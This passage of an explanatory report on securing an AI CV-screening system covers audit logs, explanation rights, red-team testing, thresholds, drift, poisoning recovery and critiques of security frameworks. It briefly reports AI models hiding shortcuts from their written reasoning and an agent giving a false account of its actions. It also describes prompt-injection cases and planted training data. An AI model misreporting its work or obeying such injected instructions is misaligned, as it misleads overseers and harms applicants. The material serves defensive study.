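These documents also do not specify what the applicant may see. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, but the article does not give the applicant a right to see the log.

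It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone Article 86. However, the right concerns only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 against it before December 2027.

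### Repeating a decision

A complete record lets the employer run the decision again, but the second answer may differ from the first because language models usually choose each token partly at random. The employer can limit this randomness by recording the settings and the starting value of the random number generator, or by making the model always choose the most likely token. Small differences still remain, because computers may round numbers differently when they process other requests at the same time or run on a different chip. If a rerun returns 43 instead of the recorded 41, that does not show that somebody forged the record. The record therefore has to include the original output, and the employer can learn more from several reruns than from one.

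Suppliers can make a rerun impossible. If the employer used a model through an online service, it could record only the version name that the supplier reported. A name such as "latest" may refer to a different model a month later, and even under a fixed name, the supplier may have changed the weights, its hidden instructions or its filters. The employer can ask in the contract for fixed version names, notice of changes and a period during which old versions stay available. It can also send the same 50 test CVs every day and record the scores, since a sudden shift in all the scores suggests that the supplier has changed something.

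### Storage and personal data

Storage is cheap for this employer. At 1 megabyte per decision, 2,000 CVs a week come to 52 gigabytes in six months. Logging agents needs more care because a program typically sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, saving every request in full takes 2.55 million tokens, while saving only the additions takes 100,000. Singh and colleagues worry more about observed capture, which can record every flow of data on a machine. They suggest summarising or compressing old records.

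Deleting logs early saves little and can destroy evidence. TechRadar's article reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip, which went unnoticed for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no logs of the Gemini breach left to examine by the time it was confirmed.

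Privacy is a stronger reason to delete. The full record contains every applicant's CV, and applicants may have a right to have their data erased. Erasure seems to conflict with a hash chain, in which any change breaks the later hashes. The employer can avoid the conflict by keeping the CV in a separate store and putting only a fingerprint of it in the chain:

fingerprint = H(s || CV),

where s is a long random number, different for each CV and stored beside it. To erase an applicant's data, the employer deletes the CV and s. The chain still matches because the fingerprint stays in place. Without s, a recruiter with a copy of somebody's CV could hash it, search the log and learn that this person had once applied.

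However, nobody can reconstruct the decision once the CV is deleted. An employer that erases rejected applications after six months can fully explain a rejection in the fourth month but not in the eighth. It should tell applicants about this limit when it rejects them.

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

The record shows the model's input and output, but not why that input led to that output. Many language models write out reasoning before their final answer, and this text can seem to explain the decision. For a CV, it might be a paragraph on the applicant's limited management experience.

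A model's written reasoning can leave out what actually shaped its answer, and training can make this worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut (a way of completing a task without doing it properly), the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while continuing to take them.

A model's account of its past actions is no more reliable than its written reasoning. OpenAI found that one of its agents had given a false account of what it had done. An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants should store the written reasoning as part of the output, since it may contain useful clues, but should not give it as the reason in a rejection letter. The model may have marked the applicant down for a career break but written about management experience instead.

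Experiments provide better evidence. The employer can remove the career break from the recorded CV, run the same model again and compare the scores. If the score rises by 15 points across repeated runs, the break probably mattered for this applicant. The test is limited because removing one detail can make the rest of a CV look odd, and two details may matter only in combination. The test also requires the exact input and the model weights used for the original decision, which an ordinary log does not preserve.

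### An applicant asks after four months

Suppose the applicant who scored 41 writes in July to ask why the employer rejected the application in March. The employer has since retrained the model four times, changed one scoring criterion and updated its text extraction program, but it has kept the weights and programs it used in March.

| Question | With the ordinary log | With the full record |
|---|---|---|
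| When did the system score the CV, and what was the result? | 3 March at 09:14, with a score of 41 | The same |
| What text did the model read? | Unknown, even if the PDF survives | The extracted text |
| Which model and criteria applied? | The March versions, if somebody can identify them | The exact weights and prompt |
| Did anyone read the CV? | Perhaps a recruiter's login, but not what the recruiter opened | No, since the system rejected it by score |
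| Would the result be the same again? | The employer can test only the July system | The employer can rerun the March system |
| Why did the model return 41? | Unknown | Partly known, from experiments |

With only the ordinary log, the employer finds the PDF in its application database and submits it to the current system, which returns 66. That score would have been enough for an interview in March, when the lowest score among invited applicants was 62. The employer can't tell whether the new weights, the new criterion or the new extraction program caused the difference. To reply honestly, the employer would have to say that a computer scored the application too low and admit that it doesn't know why.

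With the full record, a member of staff opens the extracted text and sees that the old program read straight across the CV's two columns, which put the dates of each job beside the wrong employer. Six years of experience looked like several short jobs. The employer runs the March model 20 times on the recorded text and gets scores from 38 to 44. After correcting only the word order, it gets scores from 63 to 69.

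The employer can now tell the applicant that the system ranked applications by score, that no person read this one, and that the applicant would probably have got an interview if the file had been read correctly. It still cannot say how the model weighed each part of the CV, but it can search the record for other two-column CVs that went through the same extraction program, score them again and contact the people it should have invited.

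## Testing, changing and restoring a model

An ordinary fault in the extraction program caused the two-column CV to be misread. A programmer could find the fault, correct it and check the result on the same file. If the fault had been in the model's weights, there would have been no faulty line of code to correct, and a change that helped this applicant might have harmed others.

### Scanning, rating, patching and confirming

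Organisations handle flaws in ordinary software in a cycle of four steps:

1. A scanner compares installed software with public lists of known flaws. The main list comes from the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw an identifier.
2. Staff rate each flaw, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its scores run from 0 to 10 and depend on how an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage would follow.
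3. Staff install the corrected version, starting with the worst flaws.
4. They scan again to confirm that the flawed version has gone.

The cycle also works for AI products when the flaw is in a program. In October 2026 GitLab, a platform for software developers, disclosed that a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions, which might cause commands to run in other users' names. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists a score of 7.3, the affected versions and the three versions that fix the flaw. A customer only has to check its version number and upgrade.

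The number of reported flaws is straining this system. NIST (2026) reports that submissions to the CVE list rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST adds severity scores and product details to the records in its National Vulnerability Database, but since 15 April 2026 it has done so only for flaws that meet its priority criteria. It also no longer routinely scores a flaw that the submitter has already scored. AI tools are adding to the volume. *SoK* (2026) found that the number of records crediting a system based on a language model grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software.

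A speaker at a July forum pointed out that an identifier does not show which flaw an organisation should fix first (CVE Program, 2026). The organisation therefore has to do more of the rating itself.

### How public lists treat AI flaws

The AI entries in the CVE list mainly concern products built around models. By mid-October 2026, GCVE listed 19 records in the prompt injection category. In one, a crafted prompt could bypass the step in Amazon's agent tools where a person approves code, which Amazon fixed in version 0.8.5. In another, instructions in a web page could make the open-source program MoviePilot run commands, and the record lists no fixed version. A maker can fix such a product by enforcing the approval step or restricting the commands, but the model inside it remains just as easy to mislead.

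That category covers only a small part of the list's AI-related records. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 0.52% (roughly 670) involved attacks on AI itself, and another 1.05% were conventional flaws in AI software.

Flaws in the model itself mostly do not receive CVE identifiers. NVIDIA argues that identifiers are for software, because most attacks on models exploit the way models are expected to work. It would consider an exception for deliberately backdoored weights, which are a distinct, trackable file. OpenAI's assignment policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and generally excludes flaws on OpenAI's own servers. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record a working group's view that most issues arise in applications of models. The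 group was then drafting guidance on when AI flaws should get an identifier.

Developers benefit when the public list of their models' flaws is short, but the argument has some merit because an identifier is most useful when users can look up a version and install a fix. A clean scan therefore gives the employer no evidence about how its model behaves.

People who find such flaws may also have nowhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% accepted hallucinations. ETSI's provision 5.2.2-4 requires developers and operators to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy, so the employer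 needs one too.

Severity scores also fit models poorly. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without an account, and that causes only a limited loss of integrity, scores 5.3 (medium). A hidden instruction in a CV roughly fits that description. The score would be the same whether the instruction worked on 1% of CVs or 90%, because the formula does not include the success rate.

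*SkillVetBench* (2026) found a related problem with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Skills that exposed data had an average CVSS score of 1.84, well inside the low band, but a language model used as a judge flagged them as suspicious. An AI judge's rating is weak evidence that the scores are wrong, but it is plausible that they missed the danger because it was in written instructions, which a fixed formula does not assess. OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents, AIVSS, to help organisations decide whether to keep an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. According to Huang, in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, AIVSS supplements CVSS with measures such as the agent's level of autonomy.

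Until a public list covers such flaws, the employer can keep its own list. Each entry should describe the behaviour, a test that reproduces it, the affected versions, the likely harm and any temporary measure.

### When there is no line to correct

If the employer finds that its model takes 15 points off for a career break, it could reword the system prompt, have people review the affected CVs, or retrain the model with 500 examples of good candidates who had taken breaks. Retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for every CV, so it can also change the scores of candidates without career breaks.

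NIST's control on impact analyses (CM-04) addresses this risk. For AI, NIST extends the analysis to the model's behaviour, software libraries and data pipeline, and lists a separate test environment, CM-04(01), as a candidate control. The employer would retrain a copy of the model and test it in that environment before changing the working model.

A fix is also harder to confirm in a model than in conventional software. A scan shows whether a conventional patch has replaced the flawed version. The employer can repeat the earlier attack on a retrained model, but if the attack fails, that shows only that the model now resists that wording. ETSI requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they cannot.

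### Choosing the attacker to test against

ETSI requires operators to test a system before deployment, with support from its developers, and recommends independent testers with AI-related skills. The public contents list of prEN 18282 shows that clause 11 has headings for adversarial testing, red-team testing (in which testers act as attackers), tests of poisoning resistance and confidentiality, and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

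A result means little without those assumptions. For the employer, they could look like this:

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | Number of tries | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant | An invitation or a rejection | One per vacancy | Testers write hidden and visible instructions without seeing any scores |
| Recruitment agency | Results for all its candidates | Hundreds a month | Testers revise their CVs after each batch of results |
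| Recruiter | Exact scores | Up to 300 a week | A program searches for wording that raises the score |
| Thief with a copy of the weights | Everything inside the model | No limit | A program uses the weights to find the best wording |

Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate is specific to a particular test session and may not be reproducible, so testers should run the same test several times. The attempts must also suit the application. This employer would learn more from testing with 300 hostile CVs than with a general collection of hostile prompts.

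### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the employer draws 300 ordinary CVs at random from those it receives, has experts check every score and finds no serious error. If the tests are independent and the model's true error rate is 1%, the chance of this result is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The employer can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 20 serious errors among 2,000 CVs a week.

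For larger tests without an error, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong scores in 2,000 CVs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

One error in 300 tests raises the bound to just under 1.6%, or about 31 CVs a week. The bound in the table holds only for independent tests, so it would not apply to 300 versions of the same CV, which may all succeed or fail together.

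The result also applies only to the version tested. If the employer retrained the model twelve times a year and every version had an error rate of 1%, there would be a 45% chance that at least one version passed 300 tests without an error. If an employer keeps retraining until a version passes, that version may have passed by chance.

These bounds apply only to CVs drawn at random, so none of them holds against an attacker who searches for CVs that the model scores wrongly. Suppose a certain phrase earns the top score but appears in no ordinary CV. Testing more CVs at random would never find it. An agency that found the phrase could give it to 200 candidates and get 200 wrong scores, ten times what the 1% bound allows.

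Small chances of success also add up over many attempts, as in the tests of prompt injection. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) therefore assume in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* that an attacker with the necessary access can try a technique repeatedly. For deliberate attacks, the employer should report how many attempts its testers made, what they could see and when they first succeeded. Even if testers who saw the scores failed in all 5,000 attempts, a better attacker might still succeed.

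### Acceptance thresholds and retesting

An acceptance threshold is a result that a model must reach before release. NIST lets organisations choose their own quality metrics but expects them not to deploy a model that misses those metrics (control SA-15(01)). The table uses invented results to show how the thresholds might work for the career-break fix.

| Test | Threshold | Old version | Retrained version |
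|---|---|---|---|
| Average points lost for a career break | At most 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Agreement with recruiters on ordinary CVs | At least 85% | 88% | 87% |
| Hidden instructions that raise the score, out of 300 | At most 6 | 4 | 19 |

The retrained version corrects the career-break problem but fails the third test. A rise from 4 to 7 could have been chance, but a rise to 19 is too large. Perhaps the new examples taught the model to trust applicants' own explanations more. The employer should keep the old version, have a person review CVs with career breaks, and retrain the model with different examples. The employer should set the thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to raise the third one to 20 so that the model passes.

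The employer also has to decide which changes require new tests. In its version of the scanning control, RA-05, NIST calls for a scan after "significant" changes to the model or pipeline. ETSI's provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that developers treat a "major" update as a new version and test it again. CEN and CENELEC have a heading for life cycle triggers. Since NIST and ETSI leave their adjectives undefined, the employer needs its own rule:

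| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| A different bought model | Everything, including a new red-team test |
| Monthly retraining | All acceptance thresholds |
| A reworded system prompt | All acceptance thresholds, since the wording affects every score |
| A new job description | Several dozen CVs for that job |
| A patched library or extraction program | A fixed set of CVs, whose scores should stay the same |

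The last row conflicts with the conventional practice of installing urgent patches quickly. The employer could run the fixed set within an hour, install the patch the same day and complete longer tests afterwards if any scores changed.

Comparisons between versions are useful only if the method of assessment stays the same. Huang and colleagues fix their scoring rules and apply them to dated snapshots of a system. They assessed five open-source projects, then repeated the assessment as if stronger controls were in place. In one project, the number of attack techniques in the least feasible group rose from 2 to 9, but the worst remaining risk did not fall because other controls were still missing. Their method examines files and logs, so it complements tests of the model's behaviour.

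### Monitoring for drift

A model can also get worse even if the employer doesn't change it, because applicants and jobs change. In provision 5.4.2-4, ETSI recommends that developers and operators monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security.

Suppose 10% of applicants normally score 62 or more, which is 200 in a typical week. Chance alone would put the number between about 174 and 226 in 95% of weeks. Twenty manipulated CVs a week would raise a typical week's total to 220, which is within that range. Over 12 weeks, they would add 240 high scores to an expected 2,400, but chance would rarely change that total by more than about 90. The employer should therefore check the running total as well as each week's figure.

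A rise in the total could also mean that better candidates are applying. The 50 test CVs that the employer scores every day help to tell these explanations apart. If their scores stay steady while applicants' scores rise, the applicants' CVs have changed, whether honestly or dishonestly. If the test scores rise too, the system has changed. The employer should compare the test scores with those from a year ago as well as last month, because a shift of one point a month is easy to miss but adds up to 12 points over a year.

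### Deciding whether it was an attack

ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. CEN-CENELEC define an incident as an event that compromises, or could compromise, confidentiality, integrity or availability. They follow ISO in using "integrity" to mean accuracy, so the errors with the two-column CVs were an incident even though nobody attacked the system.

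That broad definition is practical because staff often cannot tell an attack from an error at first. They can begin with the same steps in both cases:

1. Stop automatic rejections and invitations, pause retraining and copy the logs and weights before anyone changes them.
2. Run the recorded input through the recorded version to see whether the behaviour recurs.
3. Change one part at a time, such as the prompt or the extraction program, to find which part causes it.
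4. Run the same input through earlier versions to find when the behaviour began.
5. List every decision that the affected versions made.

The fourth step takes at most four tests for twelve monthly versions. The employer tests a version in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the start of the problem, and repeats with the remaining versions. This method is reliable only if the behaviour persisted once it appeared. Retraining can deactivate a backdoor, so the employer should test all twelve versions if the results look inconsistent.

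The pattern of affected CVs then helps to separate errors from attacks.

| Evidence | More likely an error | More likely an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Just after the employer changed something | After data arrived from a particular source |
| Affected CVs | A broad group, such as all two-column files | CVs that share an unusual phrase |
| Who gains | Nobody in particular | One agency or a few applicants |
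| Earlier entries in the log | Nothing similar | Several variants of the same CV |

If a manager recorded false outcomes, no single row of data will show why, and the employer may have to ask the manager. The employer can repair the model before it knows the motive.

### Returning to a version from before the poison

Provision 5.2.1-3 requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but 5.2.1-3.1 only recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. So an operator could have the required plan but no usable copy of an earlier model.

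The employer should store the prompt, chat template, settings and programs with each version's weights. Otherwise, a restore could combine February's weights with November's prompt, which nobody has tested together. Restoring the old software unchanged would bring back flaws that the employer has since patched, so it is safer to run the old weights and prompt on patched software and repeat the acceptance tests.

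"Known good" means only that a version passed the tests used at the time. Suppose a former employee of the recruitment agency reveals in mid-November that planted applications entered the training data for the March version. All nine versions from March to November are then suspect, and the last clean one is from February. An employer that kept only its six latest versions would have no clean one. It should keep versions for at least as long as poisoned data might go unnoticed, which could be years.

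February's version has its own problems, since it has learned nothing from nine months of outcomes and may never have scored CVs for newer jobs. The employer has four temporary options:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use February's version | It contains none of the planted data | It may be inaccurate for newer jobs |
| Keep November's version and review the agency's candidates by hand | Work continues as usual | Other applicants may know the phrase |
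| Use the bought model without fine-tuning | It has never seen the employer's data | It is probably less accurate and needs full testing |
| Have people read every CV | It avoids the model altogether | At three minutes each, 2,000 CVs take 100 hours a week |

The employer could sensibly use February's version for the jobs it was tested on and have people read the other CVs. Meanwhile, it would train a replacement without the agency's applications. The replacement has to pass every acceptance test and an extra one, in which testers add the planted phrase to weak CVs and check that their scores do not rise.

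The employer also has to deal with past decisions. The suspect versions scored about 74,000 CVs in 37 weeks. Once the replacement is ready, the employer can score those CVs again and contact applicants who should have had an interview. But if it erases rejected applications after six months, most of the first 22,000 are gone, and it cannot find out which of those applicants missed an interview they should have had.

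If the model was already poisoned when the employer bought it, none of the employer's versions is clean, and fine-tuning the model again would not reliably remove the poisoning. The employer would need a corrected model from the developer or a different model, and would have to rely on people instead until a replacement had passed its tests.

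## Studies that judge the frameworks insufficient

An operator can meet ETSI's requirement for a disaster recovery plan and still have no clean model to restore. Several studies have looked for such gaps in AI frameworks, and most conclude that compliance alone does not make an AI system secure. Their five main criticisms are that the frameworks set no measurable thresholds, require risk assessments without giving a method, barely cover agents, change slowly, and lead to certificates for an organisation's processes rather than its models. The evidence is uneven, and some of the most precise figures do not measure what their names suggest.

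### Scores for vague wording

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examined how well three AI frameworks work as security guidance: the playbook for NIST's voluntary AI risk framework, the AI and data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI.

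Five researchers from outside the authors' group read the documents line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They found 136. Many were vaguely worded. For example, NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO suggests that organisations map their data flows but does not require it.

The researchers assigned each concern one of four causes, such as an ambiguous specification or an under-defined process. They also rated its probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two to get a risk score. Madhavan and colleagues then calculated four measures:

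- The Risk Severity Index is the average risk score, which can be at most 20.
- The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage is the share of concerns with a high or extremely high rating.
- The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is one cause's share of the total risk score.
- The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and adds up the results.

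| | NIST playbook | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Risk Severity Index | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Gap percentage, as published | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |
| Gap percentage, recalculated from the published counts | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Average root cause score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

According to the abstract, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks "unaddressed", but the formula behind this gap percentage only counts concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. It does not test whether anything else addresses them. The published percentages also do not match the paper's counts, which give almost the same result for all three frameworks, possibly because the counts come from a risk matrix and the percentages from a formula with different cut-offs. The paper's discussion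 gives a third figure for NIST, 56.41%.

The causes' shares add up to 1, so the average root cause score is always 1 divided by the number of causes and does not measure security. ALTAI scores 0.33 because its concerns have three causes instead of four.

The Attack Vector Potential Index mainly measures how unevenly the concerns are spread across the causes. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes. A document with a single trivial flaw would score 1, the worst possible result. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces all three published values without using the risk scores.

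The remaining measure, the Risk Severity Index, depends entirely on the five researchers' ratings. They agreed closely on which passages were a concern, with a reliability of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Madhavan and colleagues give no reliability figure for the probability and severity ratings, and the researchers settled their differences by discussion. Four industry experts checked only some of the concerns, mainly the highest-rated ones, and their review led the researchers to remove 12.

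The method comes from an earlier audit of three conventional security standards, which found 148 issues, so the total of 136 does not show that AI frameworks are worse than others. Some of the incidents used to illustrate the risks are also poor examples. The 2015 Anthem data breach and the 2017 Cloudflare leak predate NIST's 2023 framework, and neither was a failure of an AI system.

Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the ICO and ALTAI documents were not designed as security standards, and object mainly to organisations using them that way. Their examples support this objection better than their scores do. An employer that relied only on these documents would find few requirements an assessor could check.

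### What a measurable requirement would look like

The *AI Security Priorities* agenda (Gekker et al., July 2026) makes a similar complaint about vagueness. Its authors come from the AI security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations. Its chapter on standards argues that a standard has to establish which components need protection, what threats they face and how much protection is adequate. It leaves the last question to further research.

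They would replace a duty to "adequately protect" weights with specific technical controls whose properties can be measured, such as encryption and network segmentation. A monitoring standard would specify how quickly a system must detect an attack, how many false alarms it may raise and what it must cover. For the employer, such a rule might require a filter to catch 95% of a fixed set of hidden instructions while flagging no more than 1% of honest CVs, or about 20 a week.

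The agenda's rankings are less reliable than its analysis. After five scoping interviews, 14 workshop participants rated the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts estimated the effort involved. The organisers converted the five-point importance scale to values of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all 14 participants gave a project 4 points, its average would be 10, but if one participant gave it 5 instead, the average would rise to 16.4. Standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness, and that position could therefore depend on one or two people. Individual authors wrote the detailed chapters afterwards, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the workshop.

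Some authors could also profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of the three own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. According to the disclosure statement, the recommendations on standards, audits and red-teaming could expand the company's market. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools of the kind covered in the chapter on agents. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. Readers can check the complaint about thresholds themselves, since ETSI requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks without specifying how strong.

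*A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) cites a review which found that conventional standards, too, generally encourage organisations to use metrics but rarely propose specific ones. The paper also reports that hardly any security metric has a solid theoretical or empirical foundation. The bodies that write AI standards therefore have few proven thresholds to copy.

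### Duties to assess risk without a method

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, objects that ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but leaves the method to each organisation. *CORTEX* (2025) makes the same objection to NIST's AI risk framework and adds that the AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers without ranking technical vulnerabilities. Huang and colleagues find that NIST's framework and the UK NCSC's machine learning principles centre on governance and life cycle guidance. The gap is real, but all three papers propose their own scoring method, which gives the researchers a reason to emphasise it.

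Two employers could use the scale that Madhavan's researchers used and rate the risk of a hidden instruction in a CV differently. One might rate it seldom and negligible (2 × 1 = 2) and accept the risk. The other might rate it likely and moderate (4 × 2 = 8), which is enough for a high rating. Both could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit if they followed and documented their own methods.

A more elaborate calculation might not settle the disagreement. Huwyler wants organisations to simulate their likely financial losses, but notes that conventional vulnerability databases do not track how often models give false or biased answers. They would have to estimate many of these frequencies themselves, so the result would look more precise than the information behind it.

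A conventional standard can at least provide a structure for measurement. *RMF* (2024) applies ISO/IEC 27004, the standard on measuring information security, to neural networks. Its tool runs attacks on a network and records the attacker's effort, including the number of steps, computing resources and time. It measures damage by the effect on results such as accuracy, then combines effort and damage into a risk value. The value covers only the attacks the tool runs, but two organisations that ran the same attacks could compare their results.

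### What the existing catalogues leave out

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes IT-Grundschutz, a catalogue of ready-made security modules that is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001 but more technical. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, compared the 2023 edition with an AI security framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The comparison had four steps:

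1. Identify common uses of AI.
2. Describe the hardware, models, data and processes that each use needs.
3. Match these to existing modules.
4. Define threats and requirements for everything left over.

Many existing modules carried over, including those on data protection, backups, cloud services, outsourcing and general software. Pötsch found four new modules necessary:

| New module | What it covers |
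|---|---|
| AI cyber governance | Responsibilities, compliance and monitoring |
| Data | Protection, origin and quality of the data that AI uses |
| AI model | Information security risks and manipulation of the model |
| AI platform | Secure setup and operation throughout the life cycle |

The number of modules, four, depends partly on how one groups the requirements. Another author might have combined the data and model modules or added one for agents. Pötsch worked alone and does not publish the table matching threats to requirements, so readers cannot check each decision. The comparison was also likely to favour extending existing controls, because ENISA's framework is built that way. The comparison is still useful evidence that a detailed conventional catalogue covers much of an AI system's infrastructure but not its data and model.

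Agents are a larger omission. Gekker and colleagues regard NIST and ISO guidance as a strong foundation, but find it less specific about systems that use tools, keep a memory and carry out many steps. They point out that approval by two people, a standard conventional control, may not work when agents replace the people, because two agents trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, which two human reviewers usually don't.

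Two reviewers who each miss 10% of bad actions will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if the second always makes the same mistakes as the first. An employer that let one agent write rejections and another approve them could therefore appear to have a two-person rule without its protection. Gekker and colleagues recommend human review, hardware-enforced limits, or mathematical proofs of what a system can do. Their own risk framework for agents is still an outline.

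### Certificates and the people who issue them

For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about trustworthy AI in general. Three considered ISO standards no longer sufficient and wanted real-time, technology-based assessments of AI systems. Two wanted certificates with quantifiable validation, and two reported financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. Eleven noted a lack of AI-specific standards, and eight noted a lack of tools for assessing AI.

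Participants described audits that focused on whether documents existed rather than how good they were. Some outside auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, and some employees' bonuses depended on certification.

Three of 15 participants is weak support for a general verdict on ISO standards, especially as the researchers found the participants through their own professional networks. But most of the criticism came from people close to the subject. Of the six participants who worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, five complained about ISO standards, validation or pressure on auditors.

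In their chapter on auditing, Gekker and colleagues argue that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to verify compliance with existing standards. They want audit procedures that test what an organisation actually does, with continuous checks between audits. Under their proposal, auditors would rotate and could not also advise their clients, much as US law has required in financial auditing since the Enron scandal. They also propose studies to test whether different auditors reach the same conclusion and whether organisations with good audit results have fewer incidents.

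This chapter is the closest to Irregular's business, but it does not exaggerate what an audit can do. According to the chapter, no reliable tools exist for testing many AI-specific attacks. An auditor could try known hidden instructions on the employer's model, for instance, but could not certify that the model has no backdoor.

### The case for the frameworks

Organisations are supposed to combine these documents. Madhavan and colleagues list auditing each framework in isolation as a limitation, because they would have counted a gap in one even if another covered it. CEN and CENELEC deliberately leave the security of servers to other standards. An employer that uses ISO/IEC 27001 for its infrastructure, ISO/IEC 27090 for AI threats and ETSI's standard for the system has fewer gaps than it would with any one of them alone. But the employer has to work out how the three fit together, and Pötsch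 notes that the ISO standards do not clearly define where an information security management system ends and an AI management system begins.

Flexible wording also allows a standard to cover new attacks. ISO/IEC 27001 does not mention prompt injection, but an employer could add it to a risk assessment as soon as researchers described it. A list of forbidden phrases written at that time would be nearly useless today because attackers can reword their instructions.

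Flexible wording matters because standards take years to write. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, and the standard appeared in October 2026. Gekker and colleagues report that AI systems solved fewer than 14% of a set of real-world coding tasks in early 2024 and more than 75% by late 2025. A numerical limit that experts agreed on at the start of that period would probably have been out of date by the end. However, flexible wording only helps organisations that keep their risk assessments current.

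Sources disagree more about how far conventional frameworks can be adapted. ENISA argues that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some of its risks if organisations receive guidance on applying them, but it acknowledges that this approach has limits. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that NIST organised its AI risk framework much like its Cybersecurity Framework, with a few broad functions divided into more detailed guidance, which makes it easier for security staff to learn.

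RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* distinguishes 31 classes of AI vulnerability and concludes that most differ fundamentally from software flaws. Many can be only partly patched and need other safeguards, such as continuous monitoring and checks on where components came from. RAND still recommends adding these vulnerabilities to global standards. The dispute is therefore whether AI needs new controls as well as guidance on existing ones. Flaws that can be only partly patched suggest that adding explanatory text to a patching control is not enough.

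Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations reported having a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. Organisations without such a process have a more basic problem than the quality of the frameworks, and even a vague framework would probably be an improvement for them.

### Whether ordinary failures cause most incidents

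Defenders of conventional frameworks can also argue that many incidents at AI companies start with ordinary failures, such as a stolen password or an overly broad permission. The Binance theft and the reported misuse of a contractor's access at Anthropic fit this pattern, but two well-known cases do not show how common it is.

Huwyler came closest to a test by classifying 133 cases that the public AI Incident Database recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025.

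| Category | Cases | Share | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% | Combines prompt injection with deepfakes and disinformation |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% | Needs no attacker |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% | Combines compromised models with flaws in ordinary software |
| The other six categories | 9 | 7% | Includes poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks and theft of intellectual property |

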